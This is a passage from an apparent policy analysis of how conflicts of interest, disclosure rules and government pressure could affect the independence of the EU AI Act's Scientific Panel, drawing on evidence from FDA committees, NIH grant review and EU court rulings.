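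These sums are large, but they don't show that anyone sold a vote. The FDA and drug companies both hire leading specialists, so many of the 107 advisers would have received money even if they had never advised the agency. Piller's sample also includes only approved drugs. Distinguishing rewards from ordinary business would require comparing advisers who voted yes with those who voted no, or with equally prominent doctors who never served on a committee.

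The prospect of future work can influence an adviser even if no one has secretly promised her any. If she sees that earlier advisers went on to well-paid consulting and that the harshest critic among them did not, she can infer that criticism would hurt her own chances. No declaration form can capture that expectation, and the EU's panel has no cooling-off period after service to weaken it.

### Whether companies buy agreement or find it

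A company choosing scientists for its advisory board is unlikely to invite people who think its product is useless. Those who join will therefore vote for the product more often than other experts, even if the fee has no effect on them. Experts who own shares in the company will also vote for it more often, since people tend to buy shares in companies they believe in.

Officials also affect the figures when they choose which experts can serve. If the FDA gives waivers only to people it considers fair-minded, the conflicted advisers who serve will look less biased than conflicted experts in general. That makes the effect of money look too small, whereas selection by companies makes it look too large.

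A better study would follow the same expert before and after she formed a financial tie to a company, or compare her votes on that company's products with her votes on similar products made by others. Pham-Kanter comes closer to this by separating experts with ties to only one company from those with ties to several, but the two groups may also differ in other ways that affect their votes.

She has suggested three explanations for her result, according to Relias Media: advisers with several ties may depend less on any one company, know more, or be more sceptical. David Shlaes, a former head of infectious disease research at the drug company Wyeth, favours the second explanation. In ACSH's account, he argues that the people whom many companies want to hire are the real experts, and the least likely to let a payment sway them. He may be right, but as a former industry executive he has some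 reason to like this explanation, and the voting data fit the other two equally well.

The choice of safeguard depends heavily on the cause. If money changes minds, making an expert sell her shares or wait two years after a consulting job should help. If companies pick people who already agree with them, neither measure will change her advice. Officials would instead have to look at what she has said and published, and make sure others on the panel start from a different view.

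But the cause matters much less for deciding who should lead a case. An expert who sits on a company's advisory board is more likely to favour that company either way, so officials can keep her away from its cases without first finding out why.

### What experts with ties know

The strongest argument for tolerating some bias comes from research funding. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work.

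Connected reviewers tend to like the work they cite, and that work may be good. To account for this, Li compared applicants who had the same number of connected reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them, because permanent members of NIH committees carry more weight than temporary ones. She judged each application's quality by the publications and citations that came out of the research, including for applicants who were turned down.

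Connected reviewers favored applicants in their own area more than the quality of the proposals justified, but they were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones in that area. The gain in information slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so excluding them all would probably have made funding decisions worse.

Li's careful study of NIH reviewers should worry anyone who wants to fill an advisory panel with complete outsiders. But the reviewers' ties were intellectual. Working on the same problems as the applicants made them both well informed and biased, so the NIH could not have had their knowledge without their bias. By contrast, an adviser can often give up a financial tie without losing knowledge, as when a model tester sells her shares.

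Cooper and Golec make a similar argument about the FDA in *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*. They found little significant evidence that advisers vote in their financial interests, and stronger evidence that their votes follow their level of expertise or their links to advocacy groups. This conflicts with Pham-Kanter's findings, at least for advisers whose only ties are to the sponsor. Even if Cooper and Golec are right about money, their result implies that financial declarations miss a good part of what influences a committee's votes.

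### What stricter rules achieved

Rules can reduce declared conflicts of interest. Kanter and colleagues (2025) found that about 43 percent of the members of the vaccine committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a conflict in 2000, compared with about 5 percent in 2024. The share reporting conflicts was therefore lower than it had been for decades when the health secretary dismissed all the members in June 2025, citing conflicts of interest as a reason.

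A trend like this doesn't show whether any rule worked, or which one, because the companies and the researchers changed too. It is also based on what members report. Lurie and colleagues found a modest fall in declared conflicts, but noted that members might have had fewer conflicts or might just have disclosed fewer of them.

The FDA's experience also shows that restricting advisers with conflicts of interest can make committee seats harder to fill. A 2007 law limited how many waivers the agency could give to such advisers. By 2010, its 49 committees had 177 vacancies (The Washington Times, 2010). Ten of the 13 seats on the drug safety and risk management committee were empty.

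Critics blamed the rules for the vacancies. Jill Hartzler Warner, a senior FDA official, denied any connection, because the agency assesses conflicts for each vote, not when it fills a seat. She had a point, but a specialist who expects to sit out most of the interesting votes may decline the seat.

Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply after Congress in effect excluded advisers with financial conflicts. This kind of loss can go unnoticed when seats stay filled. But seven of the 16 committees Lurie studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent before the law, so some fields evidently had enough qualified people to choose from.

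Congress lifted the limit on waivers in 2012. According to Zuckerman's *FDA Panels*, a paper in *Science* argued that the change was unnecessary. The FDA appears to have made little use of its new freedom, since BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* reports that conflicts stayed low afterwards. If the agency could manage without extra waivers, the limit probably did less harm than its critics feared.

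The share of new drugs that the FDA brought to an advisory committee fell from about half in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to figures that the researcher Joseph Daval presented. The reason is unclear, and conflict rules may have had nothing to do with it. But an agency can have committees with very few financial conflicts and still rarely consult them.

Less direct ties attracted little attention. FDA committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who rarely take company money themselves. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked at the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active. At 38 percent of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that received drug company money in the year of the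 meeting. At 11 percent of the meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed any votes. They think their count is probably too low, because not every group publishes its donors. The FDA's form for members covers such relationships in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. The EU's form at least asks about grants to the expert's research entity, but an expert could still overlook a company's donation to a non-profit whose board she sits on.

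### The Court of Auditors' checks on EU agencies

Officials also may not apply the rules they have. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and management, examined the EU agencies for aviation safety, chemicals, food safety and medicines. It concluded in *Management of Conflict of Interest in Selected EU Agencies* (2012) that none of them managed conflicts of interest adequately.

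The medicines and food agencies, EMA and EFSA, had the most developed conflict-of-interest policies. The aviation agency had no policy of its own. The auditors recommended that agencies screen experts before appointing them, assess declarations by clear criteria, apply those criteria consistently, and deal with jobs people take after leaving. They examined procedures and did not try to find out whether any conflict had led to bad advice.

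The agencies tightened their rules around this time, and EFSA did so again in 2017. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted conflicts of interest among 59 percent of EFSA's experts in 2013 and 46 percent in 2017. Its definition of a conflict is wider than EFSA's, so the percentages depend as much on the definition as on the experts. The drop between the two years is more informative, and it is small for a period in which EFSA presented its policy as one of the strictest in Europe.

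The auditors' advice on clear criteria applies to the Scientific Panel. Officials judge declared interests case by case, so they could treat two members with the same shareholding differently, and neither the members nor the public would easily notice.

### Few companies and many ties

The drug studies are an imperfect guide for the Scientific Panel because AI has a few frontier companies, rather than hundreds of companies with a handful of products each, and many of the leading researchers have dealt with several of them. On a quick reading, Pham-Kanter's findings make these overlapping ties look reassuring, since advisers with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors voted much like those with no ties.

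That reassurance may not apply to the AI panel. When the FDA approves a drug, its competitors usually lose sales, so an adviser paid by both sides has something to lose either way. The same can be true in a case about one AI model. But much of the panel's work concerns evaluation methods and the classification of models, where a demanding standard would cost every large provider money. If an adviser has grants from three of them, all three grants are reasons to prefer an easy test.

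The statistics are also weaker than they look, because a non-significant odds ratio of 1.16 doesn't rule out a real but smaller bias. And if multiple ties become a mark of respectability, people will seek more of them. Kanter herself has warned that an adviser with one awkward tie might seek others to appear unbiased.

The findings on types of tie are probably the most useful for AI. Ownership stakes and advisory-board seats were associated with the strongest voting bias, and the EU's ban covers these ties least well. Officials reviewing declarations could compensate by treating both as conflicts in every case that involves the company.

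Other differences between medicine and AI suggest that financial ties have a larger effect in AI. A job at a frontier laboratory can pay an academic several times her current salary, whereas a drug company's consulting fee supplements a doctor's. A doctor who refuses to work with one company can work with many others, but an AI researcher who offends two or three laboratories may have offended most of the employers in her specialty that could offer access to frontier models.

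AI enforcement probably also needs people with industry experience more than medicine does. In the Washington Times report, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University argued that advising a government takes a different kind of expertise from helping a company develop a drug. His argument is good in medicine but weaker in AI, because a person who tests models for dangerous capabilities does much the same work for a company as for a regulator.

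There is little direct evidence from technology research. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* that half of the social media research in leading journals had ties to industry that its authors could have disclosed, but most did not. Research with such ties focused less on the effects of the platforms' own features. This fits the worry that company money leads researchers to avoid awkward questions, although the companies may again have chosen researchers who were interested in other things.

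The Scientific Panel's votes could provide better evidence, but only slowly. Suppose 12 of the panel's 60 members have ties to the company in each case, and the bias is as large as the ten points in Pham-Kanter's data. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 20 contested votes to have a good chance of detecting the bias, and more if members tend to vote alike. They would also need to know how each member voted, and the EU's regulation does not clearly require the panel to publish even the vote totals.

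## What public disclosure achieves

EU law requires the Commission to publish a good deal about the Scientific Panel, including its members' interests and most of its formal advice, but does not require the AI Office to publish what it did with that advice. An outsider can therefore find out who advised the Commission, and perhaps what they recommended, without learning whether the advice had any effect.

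### What the panel has to publish

Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation lists what the panel's secretariat must put on a public website "without undue delay". The table's last column shows what the Commission's page on the panel contained on 5 November 2026.

| Subject | What Article 12 requires | What it exempts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' interests | Names, CVs and signed declarations | Nothing | 60 names, and a PDF of biographies and declarations of interests |
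| The panel's advice | Opinions and recommendations; participants in hearings and the hearings' conclusions | Opinions and recommendations that would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests | Nothing |
| The AI Office's response | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing |

The panel may have had no advice to publish, since it was still defining its first projects in late November. Its only known contribution to a case is the questions it supplied for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 12 probably doesn't cover these, because a question is neither an opinion nor a recommendation. If the panel keeps working this way, it could influence enforcement for years while publishing almost nothing.

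It is debatable whether Article 12 covers qualified alerts. Alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68, so an alert could count as an opinion given in the course of a task. But the European Commission's call for applications refers to "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts", which suggests that officials regard alerts as separate from opinions.

The exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information are reasonable, and they should rarely stop the panel from reporting how a model behaved in a test. The exemption for "strategic interests of the Union" is much vaguer. It would sensibly cover a description of how a model could attack European power grids, but an official could also use it to withhold an opinion that embarrasses a European AI company.

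Article 12 also leaves open whether the secretariat should withhold a whole opinion or only the sensitive lines. The call for applications ties any exception to the EU's law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001. Under that law, institutions must release the parts of a document that no exception covers, so the better reading is that the secretariat should redact the sensitive lines and publish the rest.

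The same law lets anyone living in the EU request documents that the Commission has not published, such as an alert or the AI Office's reasons for closing it. The Commission can refuse if release would undermine an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. In competition cases, EU courts have let the Commission presume that releasing any document in the case file would cause such harm, so a request about an open AI case would probably fail. It would have a better chance once the case was over.

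In practice, the Commission decides case by case how much to reveal about its enforcement. According to Mondaq, it did not publicly identify the companies that received its safety questions in August. In November it named OpenAI and Anthropic and summarised what it had asked them.

The declarations of interests are public but hard to find. Under the call, the Commission takes technical measures to keep them out of search results, and it publishes each one only while the expert serves on the panel. These limits are defensible because the forms can contain details about spouses, children and parents who did not apply to the panel. But a journalist who searches for a member's name may not find the declaration, and anyone who wants to compare a former member's new job with her declared interests will need a saved copy.

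It would be better to black out relatives' names and keep the rest online for several years after the member leaves. Charles Piller could trace later payments to FDA advisers only because he could find out, years afterwards, who had voted on which drug.

### Whether disclosure deters ties

According to the privacy notice that accompanies the Commission's call, publishing experts' declarations helps the Commission ensure their independence, allows the public to scrutinise their interests, and encourages their integrity. Publication could achieve these aims by making experts avoid ties they would rather not reveal, letting outsiders catch false declarations, or helping readers discount biased advice.

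There is encouraging evidence that disclosure deters advisers from taking on conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) reports three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict that would let them earn more by giving misleading advice. Advisers were less likely to accept when the conflict would be disclosed to the people they advised. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, apparently because advisers liked being able to say that they had no conflict.

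The advisers in these experiments could easily turn down a conflict. But a panel member cannot undo a job she held three years ago, and a researcher who needs a company's permission to study its unreleased model may have no other way to do the work. Disclosure should therefore deter consulting fees and paid talks much more than past employment or access agreements. It could also influence people who hope to join a future panel, since the form covers the previous five years. Hiding declarations from search engines weakens the deterrent, because an expert worried about her reputation has less to fear from a document few people will find.

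### Whether readers discount biased advice

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran the best-known experiment on disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely and suggested a value. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some guessers about the incentive for high guesses.

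| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by $4 more. The guessers also became more suspicious and went $6 below the suggestion, compared with $3 when they knew nothing about the conflict. But that extra $3 did not make up for the extra $4. The guessers who received the warning earned less than those who did not, and the advisers earned more.

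Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found support for both explanations. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a remedy.

Later experiments have not always found that disclosure backfires. In 2013, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters published an experiment titled *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias when the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put their clients first. The original result therefore seems to depend on the setting, and the coin experiment is a poor match for the Scientific Panel. The advisers in that experiment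 were strangers with no reputation to protect, and they earned more the more they exaggerated. Panel members sign a public commitment to act in the public interest, and other experts can criticize their published work.

The insufficient discounting is more worrying, because experts have the same difficulty. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying both the quality of the trial and the stated source of its funding. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. But the doctors discounted excellent company trials as heavily as poor ones, so disclosure did not help them judge which company trials to trust.

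In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues gave randomly chosen reviewers at a medical journal the authors' full conflict-of-interest forms. Across 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, the forms made no significant difference to the ratings. Reviewers may have found few conflicts that mattered, or they may not have known how to adjust for them.

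Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a regulator's staff. Unlike a student looking at a jar, AI Office officials can ask for the data behind an opinion, consult another panel member and compare an adviser's work over two years. They can also give the task to someone without the conflict, which is better than guessing how much to discount the advice.

Officials have to keep working with advisers they doubt, which could make them reluctant to reject their advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who trusted an adviser less after a disclosure could still feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the information came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private. Both conditions largely hold at the AI Office, where officials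 read a form and decide without the adviser present.

Members of the public find it harder to judge how far to discount an opinion. They need to know who wrote it, which outcome the author's interests favour and how large those interests are. The panel's declaration form does not require members to give the value of grants, and Article 12 does not require a published opinion to name its rapporteur. A reader of an unsigned opinion would have to search 60 declarations and guess which ones mattered. Naming the rapporteur and contributors on every opinion, with a line on their relevant interests, would take almost no effort.

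### Whether declarations are complete

Outsiders can spot an undeclared tie only if they have another source to compare with the declaration. Medicine has such sources. In 2007, five makers of artificial hips and knees had to publish their payments to surgeons after a settlement with American prosecutors. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (2009), by Kanu Okike and colleagues, compared these published payments with what surgeons had disclosed at a large orthopaedic conference.

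The surgeons had disclosed 245 of 344 payments, or 71 percent. They disclosed 79 percent of payments directly related to the topic of their presentation, but only half of those indirectly related. When the researchers asked about the missing payments, the most common explanation was that the payment was unrelated to the topic. Some surgeons had misunderstood the rules, and others said they had disclosed the payment but the organisers had left it out.

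Honest people can leave out a lot when they decide for themselves what is relevant. The panel's members also have to make that decision, because most questions on their form concern organisations "with an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel". A member might reasonably leave out a cloud company that sponsored her doctoral students, even if it is also a large investor in an AI laboratory. The panel's declarations should still be more complete than the disclosures in a conference programme, since a member can lose her seat for making a false one.

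When the AI Office checks applications against public information, it can find an acknowledged grant or a paper co-written with company staff, but it will usually miss consulting fees, shareholdings and confidential testing contracts. Research papers also do not reliably disclose ties to companies, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found for social media research.

Open Payments, the American database that Piller used, relies on reports that drug and device companies must file by law. Doctors can dispute an entry before it appears. France has a similar register for health professionals. No comparable register seems to exist for payments from AI companies to researchers. Some foundations publish their grants, but these records cover only part of the money and include little about what companies pay directly.

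A useful register for AI would require providers to report salaries and fees, shares and options, research grants, travel, testing contracts, and free computing time at its list price. They would also report money sent through universities and foundations when they know which researcher will benefit. Each entry would need a unique identifier for the researcher, because many people share a name. The register should also include contracts that restrict what a researcher may publish, even if they involve no payment, because a company can benefit more from a researcher's silence than from a favourable opinion.

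A register like this would need new legislation, but the Commission could run a much simpler check on the panel. Once a year, it could ask the largest providers to list everything they had given to any of the 60 members, and compare the answers with the members' declarations. The members' names are already public, so the request would not reveal who was working on which case. Providers could refuse. A company might also exaggerate its ties to a hostile member, so the member should have a chance to reply. With so few frontier companies, the check would probably take a few weeks.

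### The UN panel's donors and disagreements

The UN's scientific panel on AI has drawn criticism for disclosing less than other international bodies. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) examines the panel's July report. The panel's report names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. But it does not give the amounts, the conditions, or the split between money and help in kind.

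The UN and EU panels treat members' interests differently. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU's. Anyone can read the interests he declared to the Commission, but the UN report does not list any for him or the other 39 members.

Tucker and colleagues compare several other models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the fullest disclosure for the UN panel, along with rules for recusal. Dignum has some stake in the question because, as she states, she served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

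The confidential model is easier to defend when a body summarises published research, because other scientists can check the summary against the studies. It would suit the EU's panel badly because much of the evidence in an enforcement case is secret, so outsiders often cannot check the advice and have to judge the advisers instead.

The critics' other complaint is that the UN panel smoothed over its disagreements. Its mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but the report presents a broad consensus and adds only that "no member endorses every point". Readers learn that members disagreed, but not about what. The critics also question why the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the most prominent members study. They do not doubt these members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics, which a declaration of interests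 would not show.

It is unclear whether the panel has replied to these criticisms. Its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, came out in September. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from possible future developments and does not predict a severe loss of control. This care about uncertainty is part of what the critics wanted. But the release attributes the findings to the whole panel, so it does not show where individual members stood.

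### Publishing minority opinions

Other EU scientific bodies have long published their disagreements. The regulation that governs the European Medicines Agency requires a committee that cannot reach consensus to give the majority's position and any divergent positions, with the reasons for each.

A dispute at the European Food Safety Authority shows what readers gain from a published minority opinion. In 2010, the authority's experts kept the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member dissented, writing that recent studies raised doubts about effects at lower doses and that the limit should only be temporary. The authority set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms in 2015 and reduced it to 0.2 nanograms in 2023, although Germany's BfR objected that the last cut went too far. The later limits relied partly on newer evidence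 and methods, so they don't prove that the majority was wrong in 2010. But anyone who read the opinion in 2010 could see which part of its conclusion was least secure.

The EU regulation on the Scientific Panel does not mention minority opinions, so the panel would have to provide for them in its rules of procedure. Minority opinions would be particularly valuable when an alert fails. If 28 of the 60 members vote to warn the AI Office about a model, the alert falls three votes short, and the regulation does not ensure that the office learns why nearly half the panel was worried. The members could not freely share their concerns with the press, because they must keep confidential what they learned through their work.

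The panel could allow the supporters of a failed alert to send the AI Office their reasons. To stop a few members from doing this for every concern, it could require 20 supporters, the same number as for an information request. The secretariat could publish the reasons later, without the confidential parts. Publication would give readers the side-by-side comparison that helped people discount biased advice in Cain and his colleagues' experiments.

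Publishing dissent helps a provider that challenges a fine, because the provider will quote the panel member who thought its model was safe. But the provider may well find other experts to make the same argument, and the Commission will be in a stronger position if it has already answered the objection in its decision. A hidden disagreement that came out during the case would do more damage than a published one.

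Whether to name dissenting members is harder to decide. Members who depend on a company for access to its models may be afraid to sign a dissent, or to vote against their colleagues at all. But if the dissent is anonymous, readers cannot check whether its author owns shares in a competitor. A workable compromise is to give the names to the AI Office immediately and publish them when the case ends, by which time the members may have less to lose.

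## Rules against taking instructions, and independence from the appointing government

A panel member who signs a dissent may be contradicting the Commission as well as her colleagues, and the Commission decides whether she gets another term. Rules on ties to companies do not address this problem. The AI Act protects her from governments mainly through one sentence, which forbids her from taking instructions.

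### What the rule covers

Article 68(4), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* reproduces in full, requires members to "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" when they carry out the panel's tasks.

The ban on seeking or taking instructions from "anyone" covers AI providers, the member's employer, her national government and the Commission itself. It is therefore much broader than the Act's independence requirement, which concerns only providers. A professor must refuse if her dean asks her to be lenient with a company that sponsors the faculty, and so must a researcher at a public institute whose minister wants a local company's model kept out of the systemic-risk category. A member who rings an official to ask which conclusion would be welcome breaks the rule by seeking instructions, even if the official doesn't answer.

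The rule against taking instructions can't forbid every request, because the AI Office gives the panel much of its work. Under the European Commission's regulation on the panel, members must complete their assigned tasks on time, and the secretariat monitors whether they do. The rule must therefore concern the content of the advice. The AI Office may ask for a report on cyberattacks by March, but not for one that finds a particular model safe. It is less clear whether an official may ask the rapporteur to leave out one company's models, which looks like a decision about scope but could determine the conclusion. A careful rapporteur would get such a limit in writing and mention it in the opinion.

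The ban also applies only to the panel's tasks under Article 68(3). A member whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model works under Article 92, so on a plain reading officials can tell her how to run the tests. One member also appears to be the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. He would have to follow the office's instructions as adviser and refuse them as a panel member, perhaps about the same model.

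Article 68(4) of the AI Act binds only the adviser. The EU treaties bar the European Central Bank from taking instructions, and they also commit governments and EU institutions not to try to influence it. The AI Act puts no such duty on ministers or companies that might pressure a panel member.

It is also unclear whether the Commission could dismiss an adviser for taking instructions. The regulation lets it dismiss advisers for ties to providers, incomplete declarations or breaches of confidentiality, but doesn't list taking instructions as a ground. The regulation does require advisers to serve in a personal capacity, and the AI Office could argue that someone who follows a minister's orders no longer does.

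Rules against taking instructions have a more basic limit, which is that people often adjust their advice without being told to. A member who hopes for a second term can work out which opinions would annoy the people who grant it.

### Influence without orders

The EU's highest court has dealt with this problem in two disputes about national data-protection authorities, which police how companies and public bodies use personal data. An EU directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence". In Germany, state governments supervised the authorities that checked private companies, and could cancel or replace their decisions. Germany argued that this was acceptable because the authorities were independent of the companies, and the governments only made sure that the authorities applied the law correctly.

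In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that independence excludes direct and indirect influence by the state as well as by the supervised companies. It reasoned partly that a government may want to favour companies that matter to its region's economy, a concern that fits AI closely. The court considered the mere risk of interference enough, without proof that any German government had interfered, because an authority that knows a government reviews its decisions may adapt them in advance. The judgment calls this "prior compliance".

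Germany also objected that in a democracy, officials must answer to a government that answers to parliament. The Court of Justice replied that a parliament or government can still appoint an authority's managers, and that lawmakers can define its powers and require it to report on its work. An authority can therefore be independent of those who appoint its managers, provided they have no power to interfere afterwards.

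*Commission v Hungary* (2014), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned András Jóri, who became Hungary's data-protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. Hungary abolished his post at the end of 2011, almost three years early, and the prime minister's nominee took over a new authority with essentially the same tasks. The law that set up this authority forbade it to take instructions. Hungary argued that EU law protected only this freedom from instructions and gave no individual a right to stay in office.

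The judges held that freedom from instructions is essential but not sufficient. If a government could end a supervisor's term whenever it liked, the supervisor might follow its wishes without being told to, in order to keep the job. Governments may set the length of a term, but they may end it early only for overriding and objectively verifiable reasons, and the judges held that reorganising the office was not such a reason.

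Neither judgment binds the Commission in how it deals with the Scientific Panel. Both concern regulators that make their own decisions, and both rest on a directive that required complete independence. The panel only advises, and it would be strange if the AI Office could not choose what to ask its own advisers. But an adviser can comply in advance with the wishes of whoever appoints it, for the same reasons a regulator can. The Commission would find it awkward to deny this, since it brought both cases and argued for the broad view of independence.

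### What the Commission controls

The European Commission's regulation gives it some control over nearly every stage of a member's service.

| Matter | The Commission's power | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chooses all members | Public call, selection criteria and nationality quotas |
| Chair and vice-chair | Appoints them | They must be members, and the panel recommends them by majority vote |
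| Tasks | Decides who works on what | Must consult the chair and the members concerned |
| Secretariat | Runs it through the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre | None |
| Rules of procedure | The secretariat proposes them and must agree to them | A majority of the panel must adopt them |
| Dismissal | The Commission or the AI Office decides | The regulation lists the grounds |
| Reappointment | Decides who gets another term | No stated criteria or duty to give reasons |

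The dismissal rule is fairly strong. Disagreeing with the Commission is not among the listed grounds, so on a plain reading the Commission cannot dismiss a member because it dislikes her advice. The main weakness is that the AI Office itself decides whether she has broken the rules. An official who wanted to remove her could look for a grant she had left out of her declaration of interests. By contrast, under the rules described in the Hungarian judgment, only the Court of Justice could dismiss the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, and only at the request of the Parliament, the Council or the Commission.

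Reappointment gives the Commission much more leverage. The members' two-year terms run out together, around June 2028, and the Commission can then replace as many of the 60 as it likes without dismissing anyone. Since members can serve any number of terms, they always have an incentive to please the Commission. Hungary argued in its defence that if the fear of early removal undermines independence, so does the hope of reappointment, and that EU law would then have to forbid second terms too. The Court of Justice did not answer this argument in its findings. It is a good criticism of the panel's short renewable terms, though it doesn't excuse what Hungary did to Jóri.

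The Commission can also sideline a critical member by never appointing her as a rapporteur. When choosing rapporteurs, it must consider expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any "other factors" relevant to doing the task efficiently, which gives it wide discretion. Under the regulation's preamble, the chair and the secretariat should appoint rapporteurs, but the binding text gives this power to the Commission.

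The members' best protection against all this is their right to start work without permission. The Commission can't stop a majority of the panel from sending an alert, though it can ignore the alert. The right also covers the panel's other tasks, but the Commission pays only for work that the AI Office has requested. If at least three members ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise one.

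So far the AI Office seems to take the lead in setting the panel's agenda. In November it invited members to propose topics, but these too were "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission. This is normal for a new advisory body with limited time and does not suggest interference. It would be worrying if members repeatedly proposed examining a particular company's models and the panel never did so.

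### How a company could reach the panel through politics

A provider that can't influence the panel directly may be able to influence the Commission. Suppose panel members are drafting an alert about a provider's model. The provider complains to its home government, which raises the matter in trade talks, and a senior Commission official then asks the AI Office to avoid new conflicts for a few months. The AI Office assigns the most active members a long report on evaluation templates, closes the alert when the panel submits it, and replaces the rapporteur in 2028. Nobody has instructed a panel member, and no member has a tie to the company. This pressure would still fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture if the company had planned it, it worked repeatedly and the public lost out.

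Companies have used this route before. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed voluntary codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the most general models. Mistral, the leading French developer, opposed binding rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company. The three governments may well have shared Mistral's view anyway, since they wanted Europe to have its own AI companies. The final Act kept the binding rules.

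Pressure grew as enforcement came closer. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In July, more than 40 executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the rules for general-purpose models. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

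The Commission publicly refused a pause in July 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from August as planned. In November it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which the executives had also wanted. It said the technical standards for those rules were late, which was true. Companies got part of what they had asked for, but the evidence doesn't show how much their pressure contributed. The Commission sent its first formal requests to providers within weeks of gaining its powers in August 2026, so it had not abandoned enforcement.

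Governments can also put pressure on individual panel members, and the no-instruction rule does not protect them from a foreign government. In December 2025, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, whom it accused of forcing American platforms to censor speech. That dispute was about social media rather than AI, but many AI researchers depend on American conferences and collaborators, and a panel member could reasonably worry that signing an alert might lead to a similar ban.

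The Commission needed member states' approval for its regulation on the panel, and Zenner reports that they used this to press for the nationality quotas. He thinks the quotas drastically limited the Commission's choice and could fill seats with people who know too little about advanced AI. The Commission still selects every member, so a quota doesn't let a government pick its own national. But the regulation allows applicants to submit a statement from a national public authority about their expertise, which could matter a great deal in a small country with only two or three plausible candidates.

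### A British chairman loses his job

Governments elsewhere have removed scientific advisers or filtered their advice without needing to tell them what to conclude. One of the best-known cases is David Nutt, a psychiatrist who chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. British law requires ministers to consult the council before changing how drugs are classified, but not to follow its advice. In early 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's recommendation. Nutt criticised the decision in a lecture at King's College London and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy.

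Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009, soon after the lecture appeared in print. Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Nutt maintained that he had spoken as an academic about the evidence. Johnson had some reason to worry that the public might not know whether a chairman was speaking for his council, but a disclaimer would have dealt with that. By dismissing Nutt, Johnson warned other advisers against publicly discussing advice that ministers had rejected.

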